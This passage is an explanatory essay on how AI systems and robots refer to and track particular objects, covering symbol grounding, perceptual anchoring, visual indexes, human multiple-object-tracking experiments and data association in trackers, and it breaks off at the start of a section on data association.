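# How AI systems refer to objects through sensors and tool outputs, and how to verify it

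## What does it mean for an AI system to refer to an object?

Object reference is the relation between a word, label or internal state of a system and the particular thing it stands for. People rely on it when they say "this cup" or call a colleague by name. An AI system needs it to act, because a robot arm has to close on one cup and an email program has to send to one address. Philosophers have long debated how human speakers refer to things. Engineers encountered the problem separately, first in robotics and computer vision and more recently in software that operates other software.

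Two small cases show the difficulty. In the first, someone puts a ball under one of three identical opaque cups and then swaps the cups in pairs. A system watches through a camera and has to say which cup hides the ball. That cup is the intended object, meaning the thing the reference should pick out. It is easy to identify at the start, but once the swaps begin, no single picture shows which cup it is. "The cup on the left" was correct before the first swap but may now fit a different cup. The description "the cup with the ball under it" still fits the intended cup, but the system can't use it to find that cup because the ball is hidden.

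When cups look exactly alike, only their motion can distinguish them, and that is sufficient if the camera's frame rate is high enough. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) requires its test videos to satisfy 2*d* < Δ, where *d* is the furthest any object moves between two consecutive frames and Δ is the smallest distance between any two objects. In the next frame, a cup is then at most *d* from its previous position, while every other cup is at least Δ − *d* from that position, which is more than *d*. The cup nearest to the previous position is therefore always the same cup, so there is a fact about which cup is which.

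In the second case, a user types "email Alex", and the office directory lists two people called Alex. The name fits both records equally well, and the right one is whichever the user has in mind. If the system picks the other, it produces a good email to the wrong person. This is a wrong-entity action, meaning the right type of action carried out on the wrong item. The difficulty here is mainly in picking the right record, whereas the cups are easy to pick out but hard to track as they trade places.

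### The machinery

Most of these systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes neural networks as layers of connected processing nodes, in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Whatever stands for cups inside the network is a pattern of numbers produced by this training, not a rule that someone wrote. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates for each piece of the input how much the other pieces should count.

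A large language model is a network of this kind that predicts the next piece of a text, or token, from the tokens before it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures as well. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IIR-VLM*, give the usual construction: a visual encoder turns the image into a set of features, a component called a projector maps the features into the space in which the language model handles its tokens, and the language model does the rest. In symbols, the model computes

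P(xₙ | f(c), x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

the probability of the next token xₙ given the encoded image f(c) and the text so far. The formula has no separate place for "this cup as opposed to that one". If a VLM keeps track of one cup, the information has to sit in the image features, in the text, or in what the network computes from them.

A vision-language-action model outputs robot movements instead of sentences. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal using tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a database, which ordinary program code connects to it. The data a tool returns is called tool output.

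### Knowing a cup from knowing this cup

Referring to one particular thing takes more than recognising what kind of thing it is, such as a cup or a dog, or listing its properties. Other things may be of the same kind and have the same properties.

Current models can describe an object correctly without identifying which individual it is. *ReCoG* (2026) notes that VLMs recognise the category "dog" but do not naturally recognise the user's own dog. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model may correctly report a man in a black suit, a description that fits many men, but typically fails to connect him with the brother the user mentioned earlier in the conversation. Shi and colleagues asked VLMs to search a small gallery of similar pictures for the one that showed the same individual as a query picture, and even strong models often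 chose wrongly. They attribute these errors to the visual encoder, whose training favours general meaning over the fine differences between individuals.

A robot can recognize a category of object and still fail to identify the particular one the user means. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) set out three real objects of one category, the user's own and two look-alikes, and gave instructions such as "select my slipper". The unaided model succeeded in 30% of trials, about the rate expected from choosing at random. In effect, it treated "my cup" as "a cup". Text-based aids, including descriptions drawn from photographs of the object, raised success to between 40 and 45%. Lee and colleagues' own method reached 80%. It uses the photographs directly to find the object, tints the object in the camera image, tracks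 the tinted area from frame to frame, and replaces "my cup" in the instruction with a phrase such as "the red cup".

The 80% came from look-alikes that differed in some detail, perhaps a pattern or a chip on the rim, which a photograph can capture better than words. Photographs would not help with the three identical cups of the shell game, since each cup would match equally well. Systems therefore also need a way to refer to an individual object that does not rely on its appearance.

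### The symbol grounding problem

These results bear on an older question about how symbols connect to things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of this question in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. He asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese, as a first language, from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never connects a character to a horse or a stone. Harnad thought that a computer that handles symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that the meaning of its symbols comes from the people who read them.

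In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) draws a network of English dictionary definitions that run in circles. He argues that this circularity isn't a problem for people because certain basic words connect to non-linguistic experience.

Harnad's remedy was to build upward from the senses in stages. A system first needs something like a copy of its sensor input, which lets it tell two inputs apart and judge how alike they are. These copies aren't enough to identify anything, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. So a learned detector must reduce each copy to the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything else they might be confused with. An elementary name, such as "horse", attaches to the detector's output. Further names can then be learned just by combining existing ones. A person who can identify horses and stripes, and who learns that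 a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first sight. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the detectors, and image classifiers later did roughly that.

Language models trained on text revived the question in a new form, the vector grounding problem, in which lists of numbers take the place of the classical symbols. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses this problem and credits the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière with distinguishing several kinds of grounding, including referential, sensorimotor and communicative grounding. The relevant kind here is referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it stands for. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models do not solve Harnad's problem but get around it, since they learn from texts by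 human authors whose words were already grounded. This argument is about learning from text, whereas a model with a camera can at least get information from the cups themselves.

Suppose Harnad's remedy works perfectly and a system has a detector that responds only to cups. It will respond the same way to each of three identical cups, as it should, because it is meant to detect what all cups share. Grounding the word "cup" is therefore not enough to ground reference to a particular cup.

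Roboticists call the remaining task anchoring. Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, define it as creating, and maintaining over time, the connection between a symbol such as "cup-22" and the sensor data of the same physical object. The connection should stay intact even though the cup's properties may change and the sensor readings certainly will. They observe that pattern recognition mostly ignores this requirement. They regard anchoring as the part of symbol grounding that concerns physical objects, and leave general properties such as "blue" to the wider grounding problem.

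The description "the cup at this spot at this moment" picks out exactly one cup, even among identical-looking cups, because no two cups can be in the same place at once. After a swap, however, the system needs the cup's new spot, and to get it right it must already have followed the cup there. The description therefore depends on tracking and cannot replace it. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn built a theory of internal pointers, or visual indexes, around the further question of whether a system can follow a thing before it has any description of it.

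### Sensor data and tool output

How much of this work a system has to do depends on what it receives. A sensory stream consists of measurements, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image or the pressure on a gripper. These values vary continuously, and none is labeled to show where a cup begins. *Grounding words in perception and action* (Roy, 2005) reviews systems that learned words from such input and finds that they all represent it as lists of measured features, which they sort into discrete, named categories. In the paper's simplest illustration, the features are the height and width of a region in an image, and a category consists of a typical example plus a limit on how much a region may differ from it. Before measuring these features, the system has to separate the region from the rest of the image. It also has to decide whether the region shows the same object as a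 region in the previous frame.

Tool output arrives already divided into objects. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting language models to outside programs, includes a sample tool called list_users. It returns a list of records, each with an identifier, a name and an email address. Someone else has already decided how many people there are, where each record starts and ends, and what to call each one. If two people were both named "Alex", the identifiers "1" and "2" would still distinguish them. The specification's example also includes a plain-sentence version of the result that gives the names and email addresses but omits the identifiers, so a model that used only the sentence would have to tell the two people apart by email address.

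This convenience has drawbacks. In the specification's example of a shopping basket, the server returns a string of letters and digits that stands for the basket, and the model must repeat that string in every later call because nothing else links the calls. The agent also depends on the people who made the records. If a clerk has entered one Alex's address in the other's record, the tool output looks no different, whereas a robot that doubts its picture of a cup can look again.

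Roy would not call the agent's belief about Alex directly grounded. On his account, a person who is told that there is a cup on the table doesn't have a directly grounded belief about it either. He also deliberately leaves out agents that live in purely virtual worlds. The restriction makes sense for a theory about robots, which was his aim. But people refer every day to colleagues they have never met, so a lack of direct grounding can hardly rule out reference by itself.

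*MET-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models keep track of changing situations, presents each swap in a shell game either as a short text, such as "1 swap 3", or as an image of the shells changing places with the ball hidden. The text version numbers the shells and reports every move, so the model only has to keep track of the ball. In the image version, the model must also see which shells changed places.

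### Three requirements

A link of either sort counts as reference to an object only if it picks out one object at the start. A visible ball does this for the cups. For Alex, it may take an earlier message, a surname or a question back to the user. A system that chooses between the two records by tossing a coin will be right half the time, but only by luck. How the link came about also matters. Roy requires that a belief about a particular cup on a table be caused by that very cup, through light, touch and the workings of the sensors. Causal theories of reference in philosophy share this idea.

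The link must then stay with that object as things change. Cups move and disappear behind a hand, and people change their surnames and email addresses. Roy describes a robot arm, Ripley, with a three-dimensional model of its surroundings in which objects kept their positions while the camera pointed elsewhere. A system can instead find the object again in every frame. Lee and colleagues report that this led to identity switches, in which the label jumps from one object to another, and that further failures followed as the robot kept acting.

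Finally, the link has to guide what the system says or does. An internal state might track the right cup perfectly and still not affect the answer. Roy's second condition for a grounded belief is a requirement of this kind, because the belief must support predictions about what will happen to the cup if the agent acts in different ways. Lee and colleagues tested a comparison method that shows how the requirement can fail. They trained a special token to stand for the user's object, and with it the model answered more than 95% of recognition questions about images correctly. When an arm had to select the user's cup from among three in a simulated task, the same method succeeded 54.8% of the time, against 40.4% with no aid, so most of the model's ability to recognise the object did not carry over to the arm's actions.

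Success rates can also understate how well a robot refers to objects. In another simulated task, picking up the user's pen holder, the robot with the tinted image moved the right object in 89.2% of attempts but completed the task in only 60.3%. Much of that difference arose because the robot handled the correct pen holder clumsily. Someone who counted only finished tasks would have mistaken those handling errors for failures of reference.

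## Can a system refer to an object before it can describe it?

One traditional answer is no. According to descriptivism, a thought or word can refer to a particular thing only by specifying properties, and it refers to whatever has them. Echeverri's *Object Files, Properties, and Perceptual Content* divides this view into two claims about perception. A system has to represent some of an object's properties before it can refer to the object, and the object has to be the only thing with those properties. The uniqueness condition comes from Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis of phrases such as "the red cup", which picks out an object only if there is exactly one red cup.

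The view explains how people can think about someone they have never met, such as the oldest person in a city. It also explains why "email Alex" fails in an office with two people named Alex. The question is whether all reference could work this way, including reference to a cup in plain sight.

### Two arguments against relying on descriptions

Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, argues that a system could not refer to an individual object using descriptions alone. Suppose a system detects redness and represents it as F(x), "x is red". To specify which thing is red, it has to fill in x. If it can do that only with another description, "the thing that is G", it needs a further description to specify which thing is G, and so on without end. Harnad's dictionary has a similar problem, but there the learner never gets from words to kinds of thing,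 whereas here the system never gets from descriptions to one individual. Pylyshyn adds that a system with only descriptions could not check them, because finding out whether a description is true of a certain cup requires some other way of selecting that cup.

The regress shows that some links to the world are not descriptions, but these links might attach to simple sensory qualities or to places rather than to objects. Pylyshyn rejects sensory qualities because nobody managed to build more than the simplest concepts out of them. In *Indexing the World?*, Echeverri calls this a "what-else" argument: if descriptions do not fix the reference, what else but a direct causal link could? He considers such reasoning a good guide to experiments but not a proof.

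Pylyshyn's other argument concerns individuals. A person can pick out one speck among countless identical specks on a beach, though no description of its appearance fits that speck alone. An object can also change any of its visible properties, or even all of them, and remain the same object. Vision has to cope with this constantly because it builds up its picture of a scene bit by bit. Suppose a system has recorded a cup as having property P and now notices a cup with property Q, a chip on the rim. Pylyshyn, in *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision*, writes out what a purely descriptive system would have to store:

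P(x) ∧ Q(y) ∧ x = y.

The last part is difficult because nothing in the two descriptions shows that they describe the same cup, and the system would have to look up its latest description of the cup every time it noticed something new. If the system has a symbol, *a*, that picks out the cup directly, it can just add Q(a). Philosophers call this demonstrative reference because *a* works like the word "that".

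A descriptivist can reply with a description such as "the cup that is causing this image". That singles out one cup, but "this image" is a demonstrative, so the description still relies on the kind of reference it was meant to replace. A description of the object's location is a stronger candidate, because a system could keep it up to date by recording each new position. Experiments can test whether human vision does this.

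### How a visual index works

Pylyshyn's alternative is the visual index, or FINST (from "fingers of instantiation"). First, early vision, the automatic stages of seeing that come before recognition, divides the scene into clusters of features that stand out from their surroundings. Pylyshyn calls such a cluster a visual object or proto-object. It usually corresponds to a physical object, but it can also correspond to a dot on a screen.

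The clusters then compete for four or five pointers. A cluster that has just appeared or flashed tends to get one. Thought can influence which clusters get pointers only indirectly, for example when a person moves their attention across the scene until it reaches something that gets a pointer.

Once assigned, the pointer stays with its cluster as the cluster moves. Pylyshyn describes a simple way to achieve this, which is to treat clusters at successive moments as the same cluster if most of the elements of the first are still in the second. Another possibility is a network in which the pointer goes to the most active point on a map of the visual field, and that point raises the activity of its neighbours. When the object moves a little, one of those neighbours becomes the most active point, and the pointer moves to it.

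The system looks up an object's properties only after a pointer has attached to it. It can then use the pointer to check whether the object is red, turn the eyes towards it or reach for it. In *Some Assumptions of the Visual Indexing Theory (FINST Theory)*, Pylyshyn holds that a person can judge that one thing is inside another only if both have an index. In the shell game, a pointer would attach to the cup that covers the ball. The system would store "ball underneath" with that pointer, so the information would stay linked to the cup as it moved.

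In this theory, an object's properties still affect whether it gets an index. A white cup on a white table, for example, may never form a cluster and so never get one. But Pylyshyn claims that the system does not consult a record of those properties when it assigns or maintains the index. He compares the process to a keyboard interrupt, a signal to a computer's processor that someone has pressed a key, which doesn't identify the key.

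An index lasts only while its object is in view, though it can survive short interruptions. The theory therefore covers the cups but not the two people called Alex, who are never in the email program's view.

### Tracking identical objects

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested the idea with a task that became known as multiple object tracking. Seven students watched a screen with ten identical crosses. One to five of them flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds, while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. At some point a solid square replaced one of the crosses for about 83 milliseconds, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. The crosses stayed at least 0.75 degrees of visual angle apart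 so that it was always clear which was which. Liu and Lee's spacing rule for shell-game videos has the same purpose.

With five targets, the students were still right 85.6% of the time. Across all conditions, they missed 9.3% of the flashes on targets and responded to a flash on some other cross in 4.9% of trials. Since no single frame showed which crosses were targets, the students must have tracked the targets over time.

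Viewers might have tracked the targets by updating descriptions that distinguished each one by its location. Pylyshyn and Storm described how this would work if attention can be in only one place at a time. The viewer stores the location of every target, moves attention to the first stored location, takes the cross nearest to it, stores that cross's new location, and goes on to the next target. If the crosses move fast enough, the nearest cross will often be the wrong one by the time attention arrives. For a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which this method would be right no more than about 40% of the time, even on generous assumptions about how fast attention moves, but people scored 87%.

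It is debatable how much this calculation rules out, because it assumes that attention sweeps across the space between targets. If attention can jump, tracking them one at a time might work much better. Pylyshyn grants that the visual system might record the locations of all the targets in parallel. The idea of a fixed number of pointers is also open to doubt. In the 1988 experiment, errors and response times rose as the number of targets grew, and some later accounts attribute the limit to interference between objects that come too close together, rather than to a set number of trackers.

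Later experiments by Scholl and Pylyshyn are harder to explain by location alone. The objects sometimes vanished for a moment and came back. When they disappeared gradually along an edge, as if passing behind a barrier, people went on tracking them. When they shrank to a point and grew again at the same times and places, people did much worse. Tracking by stored positions alone should have worked equally well in both cases. The visual system seems to apply a rule about how objects normally go out of sight, even though people know there is nothing behind a computer screen. Pylyshyn also reports that people failed to notice when a tracked object changed colour or shape while hidden.

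Burkell and Pylyshyn ran a search experiment to study how a pointer is useful once it has been assigned. Eleven placeholders appeared on a screen, and three to five more appeared a second later. All of them then turned into coloured bars, and people had to find a particular bar among the later items. They searched as though only the later items were there, and spreading those items further apart did not slow them down. This is what we would expect if people could go straight to each item without scanning the space between them.

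### Does vision select an object or a place?

An older experiment seemed to show that location comes first. In 1985 the psychologist Nissen briefly showed people displays of coloured shapes, gave them one attribute of an item as a cue, and asked for the other two. Given a colour, for instance, they had to report the location and the shape of the item that had it. She found that the chance of getting both right was the product of two simpler chances:

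P(location and shape | colour) = P(location | colour) × P(shape | location).

We would expect this if people use the colour to find a place and then use the place to find the shape. Nissen concluded that location links the other features together.

Pylyshyn points out that nothing in these displays moved, so every object had one location and kept it. Suppose people instead use the colour to find an object, and then read both the location and the shape from that object. The chance of getting both right is then

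P(object | colour) × P(location | object) × P(shape | object).

The first two factors together give P(location | colour). If a location cue reliably leads to the one object in that place, the third factor equals P(shape | location). The result is then Nissen's product, so her data fit both explanations equally well.

Her results also started a dispute over what the visual system treats as an object. *Visual selection of features and objects* (1991), by the psychologist Claus Bundesen, explained them with a theory in which location has no special role. Van der Velde and van der Heijden (1993), in *An element in the visual field is just a conjunction of attributes*, objected that Bundesen had tacitly assumed an "element" with an identity separate from its colour, shape and place. Bundesen defended the assumption, arguing that later stages of vision can address such an element before categorising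 it in any way. This is close to Pylyshyn's claim about indexes, and experiments with stationary displays cannot settle it.

In 1992, Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs showed people letters inside boxes, then removed the letters and moved the boxes. People respond faster to a letter they have already seen, and this benefit moved with the box rather than staying where the letter had been. They proposed that vision opens an object file, a temporary record that collects information about one object and follows it as it moves. They suggested that a visual index might be the first phase of such a file, before it contains any features.

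Objects can also be distinguished from places when two objects share a place. Goldsmith (1998), in *What's in a Location?*, had people search for a combination of features in displays where each item consisted of two overlapping forms. They were generally faster when both features belonged to one form than when the features were split between two forms in the same place. If location alone joined the features, search should have been equally fast in both cases.

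Location still matters to human vision. After attending to something, people are slower to return their attention to it for up to about a second. Early studies found that this delay follows a moving object, but later work also found a delay for places, so human vision apparently keeps track of both. The experiments still count against the idea that vision treats an object as nothing more than whatever occupies a certain place.

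### Reference without concepts

Psychological evidence that people track objects does not by itself show that tracking amounts to reference. Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) give a philosophical argument for that link in *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*. They distinguish individuating an object, which means registering it as a distinct thing that lasts over time, from identifying it as a cup or a colleague. Identifying an object takes concepts, but they argue that individuating it takes only an object file, and that opening a file for an object is enough to make "that" refer to it.

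In Pylyshyn's account, the index that links a viewer to an object contains no information about the object. Raftopoulos and Müller say instead that nonconceptual content fixes the reference. This content is information about position, motion, shape or colour that vision extracts directly from the scene, and a viewer can have it without possessing the concept "round" or even the concept "object". It fixes reference because it comes from the object through an unbroken causal chain, even if it also fits other objects.

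This explains how someone can be wrong about a thing and still refer to it. A person who takes a bowl for a cup and says "that's a cup" has said something false about the bowl, because the file was open for the bowl all along. The theory also covers cases where one object has two files. In an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, two commuters see the same man on the train every morning and one evening see him on television without recognising him. One of them says "he is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other thinks the remark is about the man on the train. The listener has the right man in mind, yet seems to have misunderstood. Raftopoulos and Müller explain this by proposing that the listener has separate files for the two appearances and no record of a continuous path between them.

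The philosopher John Campbell agrees that people can refer to a perceived object before they classify it. Archaeologists can talk about "that thing" without knowing what it is. But he holds that conscious attention is also necessary. As Raftopoulos and Müller present his view, a low-level kind of attention can select a location and join the features found there without awareness, but a person has to attend to a cup consciously to know what "that cup" refers to and to act on it deliberately.

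Campbell does give properties a role, which Echeverri illustrates with the Ishihara test for colour blindness. In this test, green dots form a numeral among dots of other colours. Someone with normal colour vision uses the difference in hue to separate the numeral from its background. Campbell considers this ability more basic than forming the belief that the numeral is green.

Raftopoulos and Müller object that Campbell relies on a theory in which vision constructs objects by joining features at a location, whereas the tracking evidence suggests that vision separates objects first. They also argue that the kind of consciousness he relies on, which makes information available for reports and judgements, brings concepts with it and so restarts the regress. They propose instead a simpler form of awareness, the bare experience of seeing something, which they think needs neither attention nor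 concepts. A 2023 review by Cavanagh and colleagues lends some support to the idea that much processing happens before attention, citing studies of anaesthetised people and monkeys, and of stimuli that influence people who have not consciously seen them.

That evidence does not refute Campbell, because his claim is about knowing what one refers to, and an anaesthetised patient does not have that knowledge. If he is right, a tracking program without consciousness could select a cup and keep tracking it without knowing what "that cup" refers to. Raftopoulos and Müller's account of how a file gets its referent does not rule out a machine, although they also think that a person who demonstrates an object must be aware of it in some way.

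### Grouping, features and kinds

Echeverri thinks that both sides have overlooked a third possibility. Before a file can open, the visual system has to group the edges and surfaces that belong together and identify which side of a border is the object. The results can be wrong. For example, a dense swarm of bees approaching from far away can look like a single moving body. An object file opens and tracks it, but there is no single body for the file to refer to. A theory with only causal links has trouble explaining why the file opened, since the object that was supposed to cause it to open does not exist.

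Echeverri's explanation is that vision represents many elements as one solid thing, correctly for a person and incorrectly for the swarm. He writes the content that fixes reference as a function f(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ) of a sequence of dots, lines and surfaces. The file refers to an object only if matching elements exist in the world and have caused the representation in the right way. The properties belong to the parts rather than the object, so this is not descriptivism. We also have to settle what counts as one object before we can ask whether exactly one object fits a description. Echeverri admits that he has not ended the regress, since something must still connect the representations of dots and lines to actual dots and lines, but he replies that explaining a complex ability by simpler ones is progress. The proposal suits cameras well, because segmentation software makes the same kind of error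 when it outlines two touching cups as one.

Echeverri also objects to Pylyshyn's view that thought has no access to the indexing mechanism. In a tracking experiment, people can follow an instruction to track the crosses that flashed, which seems to require that the instruction affect which crosses get indexes. Pylyshyn answers that people direct their attention to the flashing crosses and the indexes follow automatically. Echeverri replies that the information still reaches the mechanism, even if indirectly. He accepts that the evidence for tracking is solid and rejects only the claim that the mechanism is isolated from thought. His objection matters for any machine that follows instructions, since a user who says "watch that cup" has to be able to influence where the pointer goes.

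Another objection is that tracking uses properties after all. Pylyshyn accepts that people may remember the layout of the targets and use it to recover one they have lost. Raftopoulos and Müller allow that vision draws on colour and shape when a scene is complex. In an experiment by Blaser, Pylyshyn and Holcombe, people tracked one of two objects that occupied the same spot and changed only in their features. The viewers could not have told the two apart by position, so they must have followed the gradual change in features.

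The standard reply, that a mechanism can respond to a property without storing a description of it, is fair for human vision but helps less with software. Many tracking programs explicitly store each object's coordinates and look for the nearest match in the next frame, which is close to the method that Pylyshyn and Storm tried to rule out in people. Such a program uses a description at every step, but the description alone does not determine which cup a label refers to. If the stored position is slightly out of date and a second cup has just moved into it, the label does not start referring to the second cup just because that cup fits the description. The label's reference depends on which cup the program had been following. A machine can therefore use descriptions to maintain a reference that did not come from a description.

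It can also be unclear what counts as one object. Suppose a pointer attaches to a cup with a ball under it. Does it stand for the cup, the cup and the ball together, or just the visible front of the cup? The tracking data are identical under all three answers while the cup and ball slide together, but not once someone lifts the cup and leaves the ball on the table. Many philosophers hold that only a sortal concept can decide such cases. A sortal concept, such as "cup", includes a rule for counting cups and for telling when one has ceased to exist.

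Pylyshyn largely concedes this. He says that singling out a physical object in the full sense requires concepts, and that an index picks out something less. He insists only that concepts are not enough either. Raftopoulos and Müller concede less. They think built-in rules of vision, such as treating neighbouring parts that move rigidly together as one thing, ensure that people see a rabbit rather than a collection of attached rabbit parts. Studies of infants suggest that these rules are not the full explanation. Eight-month-olds keep track of a pile-like object that goes behind a screen, but not if they have seen it poured from a beaker or taken apart and put back together. Knowledge might affect what they treat as an object, though Pylyshyn thinks the result might also be an automatic effect of what they have just seen. Either way, a pointer alone does not fully determine what it refers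 to, and a system often needs the task to settle the rest, as when a robot told to fetch the cup should leave the ball behind.

### When a pointer slips

With five targets, the students in the 1988 experiment made mistakes on about one trial in seven. In some of these trials, they may have lost a target. In others, a pointer presumably moved from a target to a cross that passed nearby. What did the pointer refer to after it moved?

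Pylyshyn's theory makes it hard to call this an error. He tests whether someone represents a thing under a concept by asking whether they could misperceive it, as a hiker can misperceive a rope as a snake. A purely causal connection, he writes, "has no room for misperception". An index does not represent its object as anything, so it cannot represent it as something it is not. Pylyshyn also lists as an assumption that only the continued attachment of the index makes a visual object count as the "same" one. On that definition, an index cannot move to a different object, because whatever it is attached to counts as the object it was on before.

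The 1988 paper has a stricter standard. Pylyshyn and Storm define the "same feature" on the retina as the series of retinal features that correspond to a single feature in the world, so a pointer that starts on one cross and ends on another has failed. The two statements are compatible if we distinguish visual objects from physical ones, because the pointer then follows a single visual object that corresponds first to one cross and then to another. This distinction resolves the conflict for the theory of vision, but it doesn't help a robot that has to grasp a physical cup.

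Suppose a tracking program attaches the label "cup 1" to the cup that hides the ball, and the label slips to a neighbouring cup during the second swap. One can say that "cup 1" now refers to the neighbouring cup, since the program is connected to that cup. On this view, the label is not wrong, but the stored note "ball underneath" is now false because the ball is still under the original cup. Anyone who judges trackers this way would have to look for errors in what the system reports and stores about its objects. A robot that reached for the neighbouring cup would be reaching for the cup its label refers to, although the user would rightly complain of a wrong-entity action.

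One can also say that "cup 1" still stands for the original cup and that the program now misrepresents where that cup is. Engineers speak this way when they count an identity switch as an error, even if the program has not yet output anything false. But the label is now connected to the wrong cup, so that connection cannot determine which cup is correct. The standard for correctness has to come from the user's instruction, the test designer's record of which cup is which, or perhaps the mechanism's purpose, as teleosemantic theories propose.

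Echeverri's swarm of bees suggests a third answer, that "cup 1" refers to nothing after the slip. The file now treats stages of two different cups as one cup, much as vision treats the bees as one body, and on this view a file with a mistaken grouping refers to nothing. A tester who accepted this would disregard everything the program reports under that label until someone points out the cup again. That seems too harsh for a brief slip between two solid, well-separated cups, since there is still a real object at the end of the causal chain, even if it is the wrong one.

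The most practical way to judge a machine is to record, for every frame, which object the label is connected to and which object it is supposed to stand for. A slip is any frame in which the two differ, so we can identify slips without deciding what the label "really" refers to. The record also catches errors that a check of the final answer would miss. If "cup 1" slips to the neighbouring cup in the second swap and happens to slip back in the fourth, the program names the right cup at the end, even though the label was on the wrong cup for half the game.

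## How do robots and video trackers keep one label on one object?

Roboticists needed each name in a robot's plan to keep referring to the same physical object, and computer-vision researchers needed to follow people and cars through video. In both cases, a program has to match the objects in each new image to the objects already on record.

### The anchoring problem

A robot's planning program may produce a step such as "go near b1", where the symbol b1 stands for a gas bottle, but the motors need coordinates taken from a camera image. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) gave the first general definition of the problem of connecting such symbols to sensor data, and divided it into three operations: find, track and reacquire.

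These operations create and update an anchor, the stored record of one physical object. In the version that Coradeschi and Loutfi describe, an anchor at any moment contains a symbol, a percept and a signature. The symbol is a label such as "cup-22". The percept is the set of measurements that the robot attributes to the object, such as a region of the image. The signature is the robot's best current estimate of properties such as the object's colour, size and position, and it lets the robot keep reasoning about the object when it is out of view.

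*Have another look*, by Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, illustrates the operations with a rescue robot that looks for overheated gas bottles in a burnt building. Find takes the symbol b1 and the description "a tall green gas bottle", looks for a region of the image that fits the description, and creates an anchor. Track updates the bottle's position while the robot drives towards it. If something hides the bottle, Reacquire updates the anchor once the bottle is back in view.

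That is top-down anchoring, which starts from a symbol and a description. Anchoring can also be bottom-up, starting from a percept that matches no existing anchor. Another operation, Acquire, then creates an anchor and gives it an arbitrary name. Coradeschi and Loutfi's robot did this while patrolling a corridor, naming two green garbage cans Gar-34 and Gar-36.

Find needs a description from outside the robot. Reacquire uses a description that the robot compiled from what it saw earlier. Acquire needs no description, which makes it the closest thing in robotics to assigning one of Pylyshyn's visual indexes. The likeness is only partial, because the robot could refer only to objects that its vision software could detect, and engineers had trained that software to detect garbage cans.

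The garbage cans also show why a robot must not confuse two anchors. The robot had an electronic nose and had to drive up to a can to smell it. It had recorded an ethanol smell for Gar-36 but had no smell on record for Gar-34. The two cans looked alike, so if their anchors had been swapped, the robot would have attributed the ethanol to the wrong can, and the camera image would not have revealed the mistake.

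Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001), in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*, extended their account to indefinite references such as "a red cup", which any matching object satisfies. A definite reference such as "the cup" has to pick out one object. Broxvall and colleagues distinguish partial matches from complete ones. If a robot is looking for the bottle with a yellow mark and sees two bottles with no mark in view, each is a partial match. The robot can list the possibilities (the mark is on the first bottle, on the second, or on neither) and plan a route around them to look. But if several objects completely match a definite description, looking again won't help, and someone has to make the description more precise.

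The two people called Alex are an example of this, and so are the three cups if someone moves them while the robot is looking away. Reacquire is especially prone to this problem because it always looks for the specific thing the robot saw before.

### How anchors go wrong

*Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) lists five kinds of error. A false anchor stands for something that isn't there, usually because of sensor noise. An anchor is missing when a known object has none. An anchor is misidentified when the robot takes a familiar object for a new one and gives it a second name. A merged anchor covers two objects that the vision software failed to separate, and fragmented anchors cover pieces of a single object.

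Their remedy is to keep two sets of anchors. A tracking program updates the perceptual set directly from the camera. The reasoning program keeps a belief set and changes it only after examining each difference between the two. If a block vanishes from the perceptual set, the reasoning program checks whether something is hiding it from the camera, and if so, keeps the block in the belief set. If a block vanishes just as a new one appears and takes up more than half of the same space, the program gives the new block the old one's name.

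Mininger and Laird tested this with a robot arm that had to find a particular block, such as the heaviest, among six foam blocks. The weights were simulated, and the arm could learn a block's weight only by placing it on a marked part of the table. Each time an anchor was lost, the arm had to weigh a block again. A run counted as a failure if the arm hadn't found the right block after thirty moves.

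An agent that relied on the perceptual anchors alone always failed, even with no blocks stacked, because the tracker lost each block when the arm hid it while carrying it. Telling the tracker where the arm had put the block fixed this, but only in the easiest layout. With stacked or hidden blocks, the agent also needed to reason that an object out of sight still exists. The full agent, which could also handle merged and fragmented anchors, did well in all four layouts, though each result is an average of only four runs.

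The system could not detect that the tracker had swapped the names of two objects. After a swap, both names still exist and each is attached to a real block. The belief set and the perceptual set differ only in the blocks' positions, just as they would if someone had exchanged the blocks by hand.

Objects that move while hidden are also difficult to follow. *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a hand covered an apple and carried it across a table. With anchoring alone, the system lost "apple-1" and named the apple "apple-3" when it reappeared. With an added program that infers where a hidden object probably is from the movements of whatever covers it, the system kept the label "apple-1".

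The same system played a shell game with a small block and three identical containers. It tracked the hidden block through the shuffle and gave it its original label when it reappeared. The demonstration didn't measure how often the method works. The method also depends on the container's label. If that label switches to another container during the shuffle, the system's estimate of the block's location moves to that container too.

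### Matching detections to tracks

Whether a label stays on the same object depends largely on a step called data association. A detector marks the objects in each new frame but doesn't link them to objects in earlier frames. The tracker has one track for each object it has followed so far, and data association determines which detection continues which track.

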